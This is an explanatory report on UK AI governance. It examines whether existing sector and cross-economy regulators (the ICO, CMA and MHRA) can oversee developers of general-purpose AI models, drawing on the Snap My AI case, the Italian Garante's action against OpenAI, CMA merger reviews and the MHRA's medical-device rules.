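# Can sector regulators without AI-specific powers govern general-purpose AI models?

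## What is context-based regulation, and why do general-purpose models test it?

Context-based regulation governs artificial intelligence (AI) through its uses, rather than regulating the technology itself. Existing regulators, such as those for finance or medicines, oversee AI in their own fields using the laws they already enforce. The United Kingdom is the leading example. It has no general AI statute or AI regulator, whereas the European Union has a dedicated regime. The approach works most easily for software with one job. General-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are harder to govern this way because one company can sell the same model into every field, and some of the risks don't belong to any one field.

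### Five principles and no new law

The UK government set out its approach in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), a white paper (a formal statement of policy) that ministers presented to Parliament on 29 March 2023, four months after the release of ChatGPT. At its core are five principles, which the government asked existing regulators to apply within their own fields:

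- Safety, security and robustness: AI systems should work reliably and securely throughout their life, and someone should keep assessing the risks.
- Appropriate transparency and explainability: the people concerned should know when and why an organisation uses AI, and should be able to get an account of how the system reaches its decisions.
- Fairness: AI systems should not undermine anyone's legal rights, discriminate unfairly or create unfair market outcomes.
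- Accountability and governance: it should be clear who answers for a system at each stage, from design to use.
- Contestability and redress: people whom an AI decision harms should, where appropriate, be able to challenge it.

Each regulator was to turn these into guidance for its own field, working with others where fields overlap. The department gave the example of a fictional recruitment company whose software shortlists job applicants. The equality, data protection and employment agency regulators might jointly tell it how to look for bias and what to disclose. The white paper did not create a new regulator or give the public new rights. A team inside government would watch for risks that fell between regulators' remits.

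The argument for this approach is that risk depends on use. In her foreword, Michelle Donelan, then the secretary of state, compared a chatbot that summarises a long article with the same technology giving medical advice. The body of the paper adds that AI used to spot superficial scratches on machinery is fairly harmless even in critical infrastructure, so even a rule for a whole sector would be too blunt. A regulator that knows the field can tell these cases apart. It can also consider what is lost when a useful tool goes unused, which a rule about the technology would tend to ignore. The department thought a new cross-sector AI regulator would only cause confusion and get in the way of the existing expert bodies.

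The department also chose to keep the principles out of statute because it feared that rigid requirements would hold back innovation and slow government's response to changes in the technology. It wanted a trial period first. After that, when Parliament had time, it expected to give regulators a legal duty to have "due regard" to the principles. A regulator would have had to show that it had considered each principle, but could then have decided that its field needed no action. The duty would not have applied to companies, and the department said it would drop the idea if monitoring showed that regulators were managing without it.

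Some regulators had already objected that they lacked a statutory basis for considering the principles at all. The objection is serious because a public body given powers for one purpose cannot simply use them for another.

### One model, from training to user

The main terms are easiest to learn by following a single model. Suppose a company in California trains a large language model on a vast amount of text, until it can draft letters, write computer code and answer questions on almost anything. This is a general-purpose AI model: one whose training is broad enough for many different tasks and many different products. Older UK documents call it a "foundation model". If it is among the most capable of its day, it is also a frontier model. The company is the developer, which trains the model and decides how to release it. (The government's own glossary is looser, and counts anyone who adapts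 a model as a developer too.)

The developer then sells access to the model through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send text to the model and receive its answers. A British bank uses the model in an assistant that answers questions about mortgages, and a British hospital uses it in a tool that suggests diagnoses to doctors. Both are deployers, meaning organisations that use a model in a product or service. The developer also offers the model to the public in its own app, where a man asks it about his mortgage and then about a rash. Here the developer is also the deployer, and the man uses the model without going through a bank or hospital.

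Each regulator has a regulatory perimeter, the legal limit on which activities or firms it may supervise. The bank is inside the perimeter of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms, but a developer does not become a financial firm merely by supplying a bank with software. The hospital's tool probably falls to the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). According to the law firm Bird & Bird's guide *AI regulation in the UK*, the MHRA took the view in a 2024 policy paper that AI with a "medical purpose" is very likely a medical device, and so must meet the device rules before anyone sells it.

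The man with the rash is a harder case. Activities and purposes define each sector's regulatory perimeter, but a general-purpose model has no single purpose. Whether his conversation with the model falls inside any sector's perimeter depends on the wording of statutes whose drafters did not have such models in mind.

The FCA and the MHRA are sector regulators, each with legal powers over one field. The UK also has cross-economy regulators, which enforce one kind of law in every field. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforces data protection law, and the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) enforces competition law and much of consumer law. These regulators may have powers over a developer that handles personal data or sells to consumers, whatever sector its customers are in.

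### Strong powers, but not over models

Only the five principles in the UK's "non-statutory" approach to AI are non-statutory. The regulators act under Acts of Parliament, and some of their powers are severe. The Medicines and Medical Devices Act 2021, for instance, lets the MHRA order an unsafe device off the market, and serious breaches can end in criminal prosecution. Florian Ostmann of the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, told a House of Lords committee in evidence published by UK Parliament that existing regulation applies to AI, including language models, even where it wasn't written with AI in mind.

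Parliament has not given any of these bodies power over AI models as such. If the hospital's tool proves dangerous, the MHRA can act against the tool and its manufacturer. But the fault may lie in the underlying model, which the bank's customers and the man at home are still using. The MHRA's device powers do not cover those uses.

### Why general-purpose models are the hard case

The government conceded much of this within a year. In February 2024, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024), its response to the consultation on the white paper. The department stood by regulating use for the large majority of AI systems, but described several difficulties with "highly capable general-purpose" systems, roughly what others call frontier models.

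One reason is scale, since a single flaw in a widely used model can cause harm in many sectors at once. For example, a hidden bias might distort both medical decisions and hiring. Each regulator would see the harm in its own sector, but none is responsible for the whole model.

The other, more basic difficulty is that existing rules mostly apply to the organisation that uses an AI system, which may be badly placed to find or fix a fault in a model it did not build. The department illustrated this with an invented accountancy firm. The firm buys a recruitment tool from a British software company, which built it on a foreign developer's foundation model, and the training data reflected past biased hiring. The tool rejects a clearly suitable candidate, and she brings a discrimination claim. Under equality law, the accountancy firm will usually be liable, and the software company may be liable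 in limited circumstances. The law is very hard to apply to the developer, which is in another country and two steps removed from the firm.

The department itself wrote that developers of the most capable systems had the least clear legal responsibilities of anyone in the chain, and that existing regulation covered their systems least, although those systems carried some of the greatest potential risk. This finding is awkward for the 2023 approach, which came from the same department and secretary of state. Most of the original argument still holds. Risk varies with use, which is a good reason to regulate a mortgage assistant and a diagnostic tool differently, but a much weaker reason to have no rules for the model that both are built on.

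The response also set out a case for binding rules on the few companies that build such models, which might cover transparency about training data, risk management and corporate governance. The department suggested selecting models using a threshold based on the computing power used in training together with tests of capability, and it expected to revise the threshold as the technology advanced. But it did not propose a bill. It would legislate only if voluntary commitments and existing powers fell short and it had found measures that would reduce risk without unduly damaging innovation or competition. In the meantime it relied on companies' promises and on what is now the AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models by agreement with developers and is not a regulator. The five principles stayed non-statutory and "under review".

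### From a promised bill to "already regulated"

Labour won the July 2024 general election after promising to legislate on AI. According to RPC's *Part 1* (2026), a law firm's guide to AI regulation, the planned bill would cover the "most advanced AI models" and turn companies' voluntary commitments into legal obligations. Observers expected the bill in late 2024, but it did not appear, apparently because ministers wanted to stay close to the more permissive US approach. The government had still not released a draft by June 2026.

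Labour kept the regulators in their role but changed the emphasis. The Conservative white paper had expected them to enforce the law against harmful uses of AI. Labour's AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025 encouraged them to promote AI in their sectors, as Bird & Bird note. Ministers then began to describe the existing arrangement as sufficient. Kanishka Narayan, then a junior minister at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, told Parliament in a written answer on 12 November 2025 (*Artificial Intelligence*) that AI "is already regulated in the UK" by competition, data, online safety and sectoral rules. Baroness Lloyd, a minister in the same department, told the Lords much the same five days later. The claim is true of many uses of AI, but it does not address the gap that the department had described in 2024, which concerned the makers of the models.

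Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, declined to speculate about future legislation when asked in January 2026 for a timetable for the bill. When the subject came up in the Lords in July, the minister pointed instead to AISI and a forthcoming "regulation for growth" bill (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

Responsibility for AI policy moved during 2026. In its letter of 4 September, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee congratulated Narayan on his new post as Minister for AI, attending Cabinet. He now holds the post in both the Cabinet Office and the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade.

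The government's tone also changed that month, under the new prime minister, Andy Burnham. Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026) quotes a government spokesperson on 16 September: "We should not assume that the existing framework will always be sufficient". The government conceded less here than in February 2024, when the department expected every country to need binding rules eventually, though some readers took the statement as a turning point.

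Ministers have since given mixed signals about whether to legislate on AI. Around the time of Labour's autumn conference, Narayan said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese, 2026, *UK Wants to Lead the World on AI Safety*). In a speech on 12 October, he promised to "legislate wherever necessary" (Narayan, 2026, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*). In early December, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, still described Britain as relying on sector-based oversight (EconoTimes, *Reynolds Says Britain Relies on Sector-Based AI Oversight*). The government has announced no AI bill.

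### Five tests of adequacy

The five tests below define what it would mean for existing regulators to cope with general-purpose AI models. They are original to this report, although parliamentary committees and ministers have raised most of the concerns behind them.

1. Legal reach over whoever can fix the problem. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) makes the case for this one: developers can too easily pass liability to deployers, who are often in a worse position to prevent the harm.
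2. Access to information. A regulator that sees only what a developer chooses to show it cannot check a claim that a model is safe, and the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists the lack of statutory powers of access to models among the gaps in UK law.
3. Ability to act before harm. Some releases are irreversible, since a developer that has published a model for anyone to download cannot recall it, and a fine afterwards undoes nothing.
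4. Capacity to act. Narayan gave the reason himself in his October speech, when he recalled that early laws to protect children in mills achieved little because the state could not enforce them; the factory inspectorate of 1833 began with four inspectors.
5. A named body responsible. Where a risk falls partly to several regulators, each can reasonably expect another to deal with it.

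## What can existing regulators already do to a model developer?

A UK regulator may use its powers only for the purposes for which Parliament gave them. The leading case is *Padfield v Minister of Agriculture* (1968), in which dairy farmers in south-east England complained about the prices they received for milk, and the minister refused to refer their complaint to the committee that existed for such complaints. The relevant Act seemed to leave the choice entirely to him, but the House of Lords held that he had to use his discretion to promote the Act's policy and objects. The same rule binds regulators, so if one issues an order for some other purpose, the company can challenge it in a court or tribunal and have it struck down.

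This is why the five principles in the 2023 white paper did not extend any regulator's powers. The first principle is safety, but if the ICO believed a new model could help an amateur make a poison, it could not order the developer to test for this danger, because data protection law contains no duty to do so. Guidance can explain how an existing duty applies to AI and recommend things the law does not require. Some of the principles match existing duties. Fairness, transparency and accountability, for example, appear in data protection law, and the ICO can enforce them there.

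Regulators' powers also differ considerably. Florian Ostmann told the Lords in October 2023 that only some regulators can make their own rules, that some have limited powers to demand information, and that some must go to court to enforce anything (the Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023)). At the same session, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI and data policy, said that very few regulators, among them the CMA, could examine developers further up the supply chain.

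### The ICO and personal data

Data protection law applies to organisations that process personal data, meaning information about an identifiable living person. The main statutes are the UK General Data Protection Regulation (UK GDPR), which the UK kept from EU law after Brexit, and the Data Protection Act 2018. Most duties fall on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. A "processor" handles data on a controller's behalf and has fewer duties, mainly to follow the controller's instructions and keep the data secure.

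A developer can be a controller or a processor, depending on the stage. The Californian developer in the earlier example is the controller when it trains its model on web text full of names, opinions and medical histories, because it decides to use that text. When the bank's customers type questions into the mortgage assistant, the bank is normally the controller and the developer its processor. When the man at home uses the developer's own app, the developer is a controller again. The law covers the model's answers as well as its training. A chatbot that generates a false criminal record for a real person has produced inaccurate personal data, and controllers have a duty of accuracy.

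The duties at the training stage matter most here because every later product depends on training. A developer needs a legal ground for using personal data, and getting consent from everyone whose data is on the web is impractical. After a series of consultations, the ICO concluded in December 2024 that "legitimate interests" was the only ground available for training on scraped data under current practice. A developer relying on this ground trains its model unlawfully unless it can show that it has a legitimate purpose, that it needs the data for that purpose, and that people's rights do not outweigh the purpose.

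The UK GDPR covers foreign companies that offer goods or services to people in the UK or monitor their behaviour. A chatbot app aimed at British users clearly meets the first condition. It is less clear whether the law covers training that took place abroad before the developer had any British users. The closest UK precedent concerns Clearview AI, an American company that scraped photographs of faces from the web to build a search tool for police forces. The ICO fined it £7.5 million in 2022, and Clearview argued that UK law did not apply to it. Bird & Bird report that the ICO won in the Upper Tribunal in October 2025, and that Clearview got permission that December to take the case to the Court of Appeal.

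The ICO can demand documents through an information notice, inspect a company's practices, and order it to change or stop its processing. It can fine a company up to £17.5 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

### Snap's chatbot, OpenAI's model

The ICO used some of these powers in 2023 on My AI, a chatbot in the messaging app Snapchat. The app's owner, Snap, built it on OpenAI's GPT technology. The ICO's *Decision of the Information Commissioner* (2024) describes how the chatbot worked. Snap sent each question to OpenAI through an API, along with earlier questions, whether the user was aged 13 to 17, the user's city (if the user had shared a location) and Snap's instructions on how the chatbot should behave. OpenAI's model wrote a reply, and Snap checked it against a list of terms before showing it to the user.

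Snap released My AI to paying subscribers on 27 February 2023 and to all its UK users on 19 April. The ICO met the company the next day and then asked informally for its data protection impact assessment, a written study of risks that a controller must complete before starting high-risk processing. Snap said it was "not minded to share it at this stage". The ICO served an information notice on 19 May, and by 5 June it had full copies of four successive versions of the assessment.

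All four assessments recorded a high remaining risk to users aged 13 to 17. A controller that finds such a risk must consult the ICO before it starts processing the data, and Snap had not done so. In October 2023 the ICO issued a preliminary enforcement notice proposing to make Snap stop processing UK users' data for My AI until it had produced an adequate assessment. Snapchat then had about 21 million monthly users in the UK, according to the ICO's *UK Information Commissioner issues preliminary enforcement notice against Snap* (2023).

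Snap wrote a fifth, much more detailed assessment in November. It said it had meant to record the risk to teenagers as "medium", and that "high" was a mistake nobody had noticed in four versions. The ICO noted inconsistencies in Snap's account but accepted the explanation. In May 2024 it closed the case without a fine or an order, and warned other companies to deal with data protection risks before releasing generative AI products (the ICO's *We warn organisations must not ignore data protection risks* (2024)).

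The ICO got its documents within three weeks of formally demanding them, and its threat of an order led to a better risk assessment. That is a fairly good result for a regulator with no AI-specific powers. But the ICO saw the assessment only after millions of people already had access to the chatbot.

OpenAI was never a party to the case. The ICO considered only Snap's American parent company and its London subsidiary as possible controllers of the data, and decided that the parent alone was responsible for it. It made no findings about how OpenAI had trained the model. This was reasonable given the complaint, since Snap had chosen to offer a chatbot to teenagers and to place advertisements in its replies. But if the problem had been in the model itself, for example if it had repeated private details from its training data, Snap could have filtered the replies or withdrawn the product but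 could not have retrained the model.

### Italy's case against the developer

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, took action against OpenAI itself under the EU's GDPR, which the UK version still closely resembles. The Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024) traces the case to press reports of a bug in ChatGPT on 20 March 2023. On 30 March, the Garante temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI blocked Italian users from ChatGPT. The Garante suspended the ban on 11 April and ordered OpenAI to make changes, including running a public information campaign.

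In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million. Its most far-reaching finding was that OpenAI had not shown that it identified a legal ground for using personal data to train its models before it began doing so. The Garante also found that the company had failed to report the March 2023 data breach to the regulator, explain its use of data properly, set up age checks and run the campaign the Garante had previously ordered. It ordered a new six-month campaign across Italian radio, television, newspapers and the internet.

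OpenAI appealed, and the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the decision on jurisdictional grounds on 18 March 2026. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company that operates across the EU answers mainly to the authority in the country where it has its main or only EU establishment. OpenAI had no EU establishment when it launched ChatGPT. The Irish authority recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as its establishment on 15 February 2024, about three weeks after the Garante had opened formal proceedings. The Garante passed the continuing breaches to Ireland but argued that it could still punish those that had ended by that date. The court held that the whole case should have moved to Ireland because the Garante had not yet reached a final decision. It did not rule on whether OpenAI had broken the law.

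*Establish, Then Escape?*, a commentary on the judgment, makes the strong objection that the Irish authority may have no power over conduct that ended before OpenAI arrived in Ireland, because its power comes from the company's presence there. If so, nobody can punish OpenAI for what it did at launch. The commentary also gives the example of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which about a dozen European authorities are investigating separately because it has no EU establishment. On the Rome court's reasoning, DeepSeek could defeat any fine still pending by setting up an EU establishment in time.

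Britain does not have this particular problem, because the UK left the one-stop shop when it left the EU, so the ICO would keep its case. The Italian action is therefore better evidence of what data protection law can do there than the annulment suggests. A regulator with no AI-specific powers got a leading chatbot taken offline across Italy within days, and it challenged the legality of the training. The ICO can also order a company to stop processing data, at 24 hours' notice in urgent cases. But the Rome court did not settle the main legal questions, including the one about training. It also expressly left open how closely a foreign company's processing must relate to the services it offers in Europe before the GDPR applies.

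The ICO has mostly relied on persuasion with developers. According to Bird & Bird, its June 2025 strategy was to seek assurances that developers safeguard personal information in training, and to act where unlawful training creates risk or harm. An exception is its investigation of xAI, opened in February 2026 over the Grok chatbot.

### The CMA and fair trading

The CMA is concerned with developers as competitors and as sellers. In 2023 it began a review of foundation models under a general power to study markets, which does not let it compel anyone to answer. It proposed principles that it hoped the industry would follow. In its April 2024 update, it identified an "interconnected web" (quoted by Bird & Bird) of more than 90 partnerships and investments involving Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia.

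The CMA then tried its merger powers, which are compulsory but have a perimeter of their own. One company must gain at least "material influence" over another, and the deal must pass a test of turnover or market share. Bird & Bird count five investigations of AI partnerships since December 2023. In four of them, the CMA concluded that it had no jurisdiction:

- Microsoft's deal with Mistral AI and Alphabet's with Anthropic gave the investor neither control nor material influence.
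- Amazon's deal with Anthropic failed the tests of turnover and market share. A new test in the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 might have caught it.
- In Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, the CMA took 15 months to decide that Microsoft had a high level of influence but had not gained control.

The CMA did have jurisdiction over Microsoft's hiring of staff from Inflection AI, and it cleared the deal because Inflection faced plenty of competition. All five cases were about competition, and the CMA could not have blocked any of the deals on the ground that the resulting models would be unsafe.

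The 2024 Act also lets the CMA set rules in advance for a very large company that it designates as having "strategic market status" in a particular digital activity. The CMA designated Google in general search in October 2025. The designation covered the AI summaries in Google's search results but not, at that point, the Gemini assistant. These rules, too, are meant to protect competition and the people and businesses that depend on the company.

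The Act's changes to consumer law are more useful against an ordinary chatbot developer. Until April 2025, the CMA had to ask a court to find that a company had broken consumer law. It can now decide this itself and fine the company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. It can also order compensation for customers and fine a company that ignores a demand for information. Its first cases under these powers, opened in November 2025, were about online pricing and sales tactics.

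These rules apply to a "trader" dealing with consumers, meaning individuals buying for themselves rather than for a business. They cover a foreign trader if it directs its activities at consumers in the UK. They therefore cover a developer that sells chatbot subscriptions to the British public. When the developer sells API access to a bank, it is not dealing with a consumer, and the bank is responsible for what it tells its own customers.

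Traders must not mislead consumers, leave out important information or pressure them aggressively, and they must meet a general standard of professional care. Most of these rules apply only if the practice is likely to change a consumer's decision, such as whether to buy. If a developer advertised its chatbot as a reliable source of medical answers when its own tests showed frequent errors, the CMA would have a strong case and could impose a very large fine. The case would be much weaker if the developer had been open about the errors. If a fraudster used the same chatbot to write convincing emails to strangers, the victims would not be the developer's customers.

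Under the Consumer Rights Act 2015, digital content that a consumer pays for must be of satisfactory quality, which includes safety. The seller owes this duty to the buyer, so it does little to protect third parties or the many people who use chatbots for free.

### The MHRA and the intended-purpose test

The MHRA's powers cover medical devices, which can include software. Under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, whether a product is a medical device depends on whether its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, monitoring or treating disease. That intention is judged by what the manufacturer says on the label, in the instructions and in its advertising. How people use the product does not by itself determine whether it is a medical device.

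Two products built on the same model can therefore have different legal positions. A company that sells a hospital a tool for suggesting diagnoses has given the tool a medical purpose, so the company is its manufacturer. It must show that the tool meets the medical device rules, register it with the MHRA and report serious incidents. A manufacturer based abroad must also appoint a UK representative. The developer of the underlying model is only the manufacturer's supplier. A general chatbot may give a patient the same diagnosis, but it is probably not a medical device if its developer has made no medical claim. The MHRA took this view of general-purpose language models in March 2023.

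The rule sensibly keeps spreadsheets, search engines and textbooks from being regulated as medical devices because of what a doctor might do with them. It also lets a manufacturer know before launch which regulations apply. But a chatbot, unlike a spreadsheet, can look at a photograph of a rash and name the likely cause, and its developer can see that people ask it to. The rule gives the developer a reason to avoid medical claims, even if the developer doesn't change how the model answers medical questions.

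A disclaimer does not always keep a product outside medical device rules. Under the MHRA's software guidance, a company cannot rely on "this is not a medical device" in the small print if it makes or implies medical claims elsewhere. A chatbot that its developer promotes for diagnosis should therefore be subject to those rules, even if its terms of use disclaim medical use. Products that come close to medicine without claiming to practise it are more difficult cases. When OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Health in January 2026, it invited users to connect their medical records but said that the product was not intended for diagnosis or treatment. OpenAI did not initially offer it in the UK.

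Once a product counts as a medical device, the MHRA can order it off the market. When deciding whether to act, the MHRA can also demand information from anyone likely to hold it, which could include the developer of the model inside the device. The rules also apply before sale, which is rare among the laws in this section. They are weakest for the lowest-risk class, where manufacturers generally declare their own products compliant. Some medical software is still in that class, and Bird & Bird note that the MHRA has proposed moving such products into a higher one.

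Further changes are coming. The MHRA set up a National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare in September 2025, and its call for evidence drew 761 responses. Of these, 73% disagreed that the current framework was sufficient, according to *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026), from the health technology news site HTN. Respondents were not a random sample, but that is still a large majority. Officials seem to have noticed the problem of purpose, since the MHRA sought evidence in *Regulation of AI in Healthcare information and questions* on whether people were using products as intended.

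The Commission reported on 10 September 2026. Its main proposals, as set out in the MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026), include:

- staged authorisation, which the announcement compares to a learner driver's L-plates: a new product would first go into use under close supervision, and would win fuller approval by performing well
- monitoring throughout a device's working life, instead of a single approval at the start
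- a public source of safety information on each device, including adverse incidents
- stronger enforcement powers for the MHRA, which HTN says would include financial penalties.

On 6 October the government accepted all 44 of the Commission's recommendations (MHRA, *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations*, 2026). Acceptance does not by itself change the law. Jennifer Dixon, chief executive of the Health Foundation, a charity that did research for the Commission, said in the MHRA announcement that the "real test" was whether the NHS had the capacity, skills and systems to monitor AI at the scale needed.

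These reforms should make the MHRA much better at regulating the hospital's tool, partly because continuous monitoring suits a product whose underlying model may change after approval. The reforms seem likely to do less about the chatbot on the patient's phone. The measures the MHRA announced cover AI in healthcare and AI-enabled devices, and they do not change the intended-purpose test. A stricter regime for devices could also give developers more reason to stay outside it.

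### The three regulators against the five tests

| Test | ICO | CMA | MHRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal reach over whoever can fix the problem | Good for training and for the developer's own app. For products built on the model, usually the deployer answers. | Good where the developer sells to consumers, or where competition is at stake. | Only if the developer gives its product a medical purpose. Otherwise the device's manufacturer answers. |
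| Access to information | Strong. Formal demands got Snap's risk assessments in under three weeks. | Strong in a formal case. The foundation model review was voluntary. | Strong for devices, though a manufacturer may know little about the model inside. |
| Ability to act before harm | Partial. Companies must assess high risks before launch, but the ICO may not see the assessment until later. | Partial. It can set rules in advance for designated companies. Consumer cases usually come after the event. | Strong for higher-risk devices, weaker where manufacturers certify themselves, and absent for general chatbots. |
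| Capacity to act | The Snap case took a year from the first formal demand. | An 80-person data and technology unit, by Bird & Bird's account. | New monitoring duties will depend partly on the NHS. |
| A named body responsible | Yes, for personal data. | Yes for competition. It shares consumer law with other enforcers. | Yes for devices, but not for medical advice from a general chatbot. |

The best argument for the existing system is that data protection and consumer law already bind developers in every field. The ICO can question how a model was trained, and fines of 4% or 10% of worldwide turnover would hurt even the largest companies. These laws also do not depend on a definition of AI or a computing-power threshold that might soon be out of date. Ministers who say that AI is "already regulated" have a better case here than their critics usually allow, although the ICO and the CMA have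 seldom used these powers on developers.

But each law protects a particular interest, such as privacy or fair trading, and none protects safety in general. The rule in *Padfield* also stops a regulator from stretching its powers to cover safety. If the ICO thought a model was dangerous for reasons unrelated to personal data, it could not use a fault in the developer's privacy notice as a pretext for keeping the model off the market. The ICO, the CMA and the MHRA would have no power to act against the model that could help an amateur make a poison if its developer had handled personal data lawfully, described the product honestly to its customers and made no medical claims.

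## How could a risk from one model escape every regulator?

Existing regulators can also miss faults that are much more ordinary than helping someone make a poison. A model might mark down older job applicants, or confuse people who share a name. Each resulting harm would probably break some existing law, but there might be no regulator that would trace it to the model and get the developer to fix it. A research institute, a team of academics and the banks' trade association all raised versions of this problem within four months of the 2023 white paper.

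### The critics of 2023

The most detailed criticism is the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Regulating AI in the UK* (2023), in which the institute expressed serious doubts about the coverage, capability and urgency of the government's plan. It doubted whether the five principles would apply across the whole economy, and whether regulators and others, such as consumer groups, had the powers and money to put them into effect. It also doubted whether protection would arrive before risky models became part of everyday products.

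For evidence on coverage, it commissioned the law firm AWO to work through three invented cases. In the first, an employer uses AI to manage shifts. In the second, a lender analyses an applicant's biometric data (measurements of the body, such as the face or voice) before granting a mortgage. In the third, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) advises benefit claimants through a chatbot built on a foundation model. AWO rated the protection that a person harmed in each case would have:

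| Question | Shifts at work | Biometric mortgage check | DWP chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the law set requirements in advance? | Limited | Medium | Low |
| Would a regulator be likely to prevent the harm? | Unlikely | Medium | Very unlikely |
| Could the person discover and prove the harm? | Low to medium | Poor | Poor |
| Is there a legal right to redress? | Medium | Good | Medium |
| Is it practical to use that right? | No | Yes | Yes |

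The mortgage applicant does best, largely because the FCA focuses on one sector and has strong powers, and because the Financial Ombudsman Service settles complaints for free. This is evidence for sector regulators where a strong one exists. The other two cases depended mostly on the ICO and the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC), which enforces equality law across Great Britain. AWO thought it "not realistic" to expect these two bodies to enforce the law thoroughly enough to protect people reliably. They were short of powers, resources and information, and had not always used the powers they had.

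Three hypothetical cases cannot show how often people are harmed, and only the DWP chatbot involved a foundation model. AWO also assumed that Parliament would pass a data protection bill that never became law, although the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made some similar changes to the rules on automated decisions.

AWO's second analysis for the institute, published in late 2025, is more relevant because all four of its cases involved assistants built on foundation models. One assistant misses signs that a user's mental health is getting worse, another manages a user's money badly, a third gives wrong advice on housing or benefits claims, and a fourth, a "companion", gradually draws a user towards intolerant political views. Smakman (2025), in *UK Laws Do Not Provide Effective Protection From Chatbot Harms*, reports significant legal gaps in every case. Smakman works for the institute, so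 this updates the 2023 diagnosis but doesn't independently confirm it.

In *Artificial intelligence regulation in the United Kingdom* (2023), Roberts, Babuta and colleagues were more positive about the sector-led approach. They liked its flexibility, citing national guidance on how police should use live facial recognition, which needed no new statute. They also noted that the EU was already having to revise its draft AI Act to deal with large language models. But they thought sector regulation was unlikely to be enough for general-purpose AI. They said it was unclear whether existing powers covered the full range of risks, and that even a well-funded central team would find it hard to coordinate so many regulators. If regulators interpreted the principles differently, companies might also seek out the most lenient one.

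This last worry applies less to deployers than to developers. A bank cannot choose to answer to the MHRA, because its activities determine its regulator, but a developer can sometimes influence who regulates it, for instance by selling a chatbot for "wellbeing" and making no medical claims. Some of the paper's other evidence is out of date. When it was written, the CMA's digital markets unit was still waiting for legal powers, which the paper took as a sign that ministers were reluctant to strengthen regulators. Parliament granted those powers in 2024.

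The trade association UK Finance supported the government's plan to rely on sector regulators and opposed a new AI regulator. But its *AI Whitepaper* (2023), a consultation response on behalf of more than 300 firms, warned that firms using AI carry most of the legal duties, while their suppliers hold much of the information needed to meet them. Existing regulators might have no power to make the suppliers share it. Banks would benefit if suppliers had to do more, but some of UK Finance's members develop AI themselves.

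### Flaws that the deployer cannot fix

Suppose an update to the Californian developer's model makes it confuse people with similar names. The British bank's mortgage assistant then tells a customer about somebody else's missed payments. The FCA and the ICO can hold the bank responsible, so the bank adds a check on names or withdraws the assistant. Both regulators close their cases, but the model still confuses people with similar names in every other product that uses it.

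A flaw can originate with a model's developer while the duty falls on the deployer, as with the biased recruitment tool in the government's 2024 example. The Institute for Law & AI's *Mapping AI Policy* (2026) argues that a policy is more likely to work the more precisely it identifies a harm and whoever is best placed to prevent it. UK regulators often cannot be that precise because, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute, they mostly look at technology when it is used or sold. UK Finance pointed out that people will probably notice a bias in the original model only in the final product, where its cause may be hard to find.

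The customer could try suing the developer. As Smakman explains, a claimant will often have to prove that the developer fell below a required standard of care, and the courts have had little chance to define that standard for an AI assistant. It is not clear, for example, that a developer is at fault merely for failing to stop a model from inventing legal information.

The usual reply is that deployers can manage this risk through contracts, by refusing to buy a model unless the developer supplies test results, gives notice of changes and agrees to an indemnity (a promise to cover the deployer's losses). UK Finance suggested standard clauses for this purpose and also recommended "model cards", documents that tell a deployer what it needs to know to use a model responsibly. It added that buyers and sellers of technology have always argued about how much information to share, and that developers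 have good reasons to withhold some, including protecting intellectual property and security.

This reply is fairly convincing for a large bank, because a customer whose business is worth millions may get documents from a developer that its regulator has no power to demand. It is much less convincing for a small firm. UK Finance itself warned that a small deployer might carry the regulatory risk without the expertise to manage it or the bargaining power to get the documents. The Ada Lovelace Institute expected market pressure to push legal and financial risk onto smaller companies at the end of the chain, where it thought Britain's AI industry was strongest. Sometimes a firm doesn't negotiate with the developer at all, because an employee has started using a public chatbot for work.

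Even a good contract between a bank and a model's developer has limits. An indemnity pays for damage after it happens, and it gives the developer a reason to fix the model only if the claims are large enough. The contract normally binds only the two companies that signed it, so neither the bank's customers nor outside organizations such as hospitals can rely on it.

Moving every duty to the developer would also be a mistake. UK Finance argued that many risks are hard to reduce in the model and depend on the product and its users. For example, a hospital can make its tool answer only from approved medical sources, while the developer may not know the tool exists. The gap therefore concerns faults that only the developer can correct, such as a bad update or a bias from the training data.

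Narayan told the Joint Committee on Human Rights on 25 February that existing laws on privacy, data protection and equality apply to developers as well as deployers, and that it makes no legal difference whether a company uses AI or an older statistical method (*Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence*, 2026). He is partly right, since the ICO has powers over training, but he accepted that most of these laws take effect after release. When a member asked which regulators could block a system before deployment, his only example was the conditions on automated decisions in the 2025 data Act. Three weeks earlier, the ICO and the EHRC had told the same committee that they had no power to veto a new AI product.

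### Fields with little or scattered regulation

Some uses of a model have no regulator of their own. The Ada Lovelace Institute listed recruitment and employment, parts of education and policing, the government's handling of tax and benefits, and unregulated businesses such as shops. UK Finance also identified recruitment as a high-impact use without a clear sector regulator.

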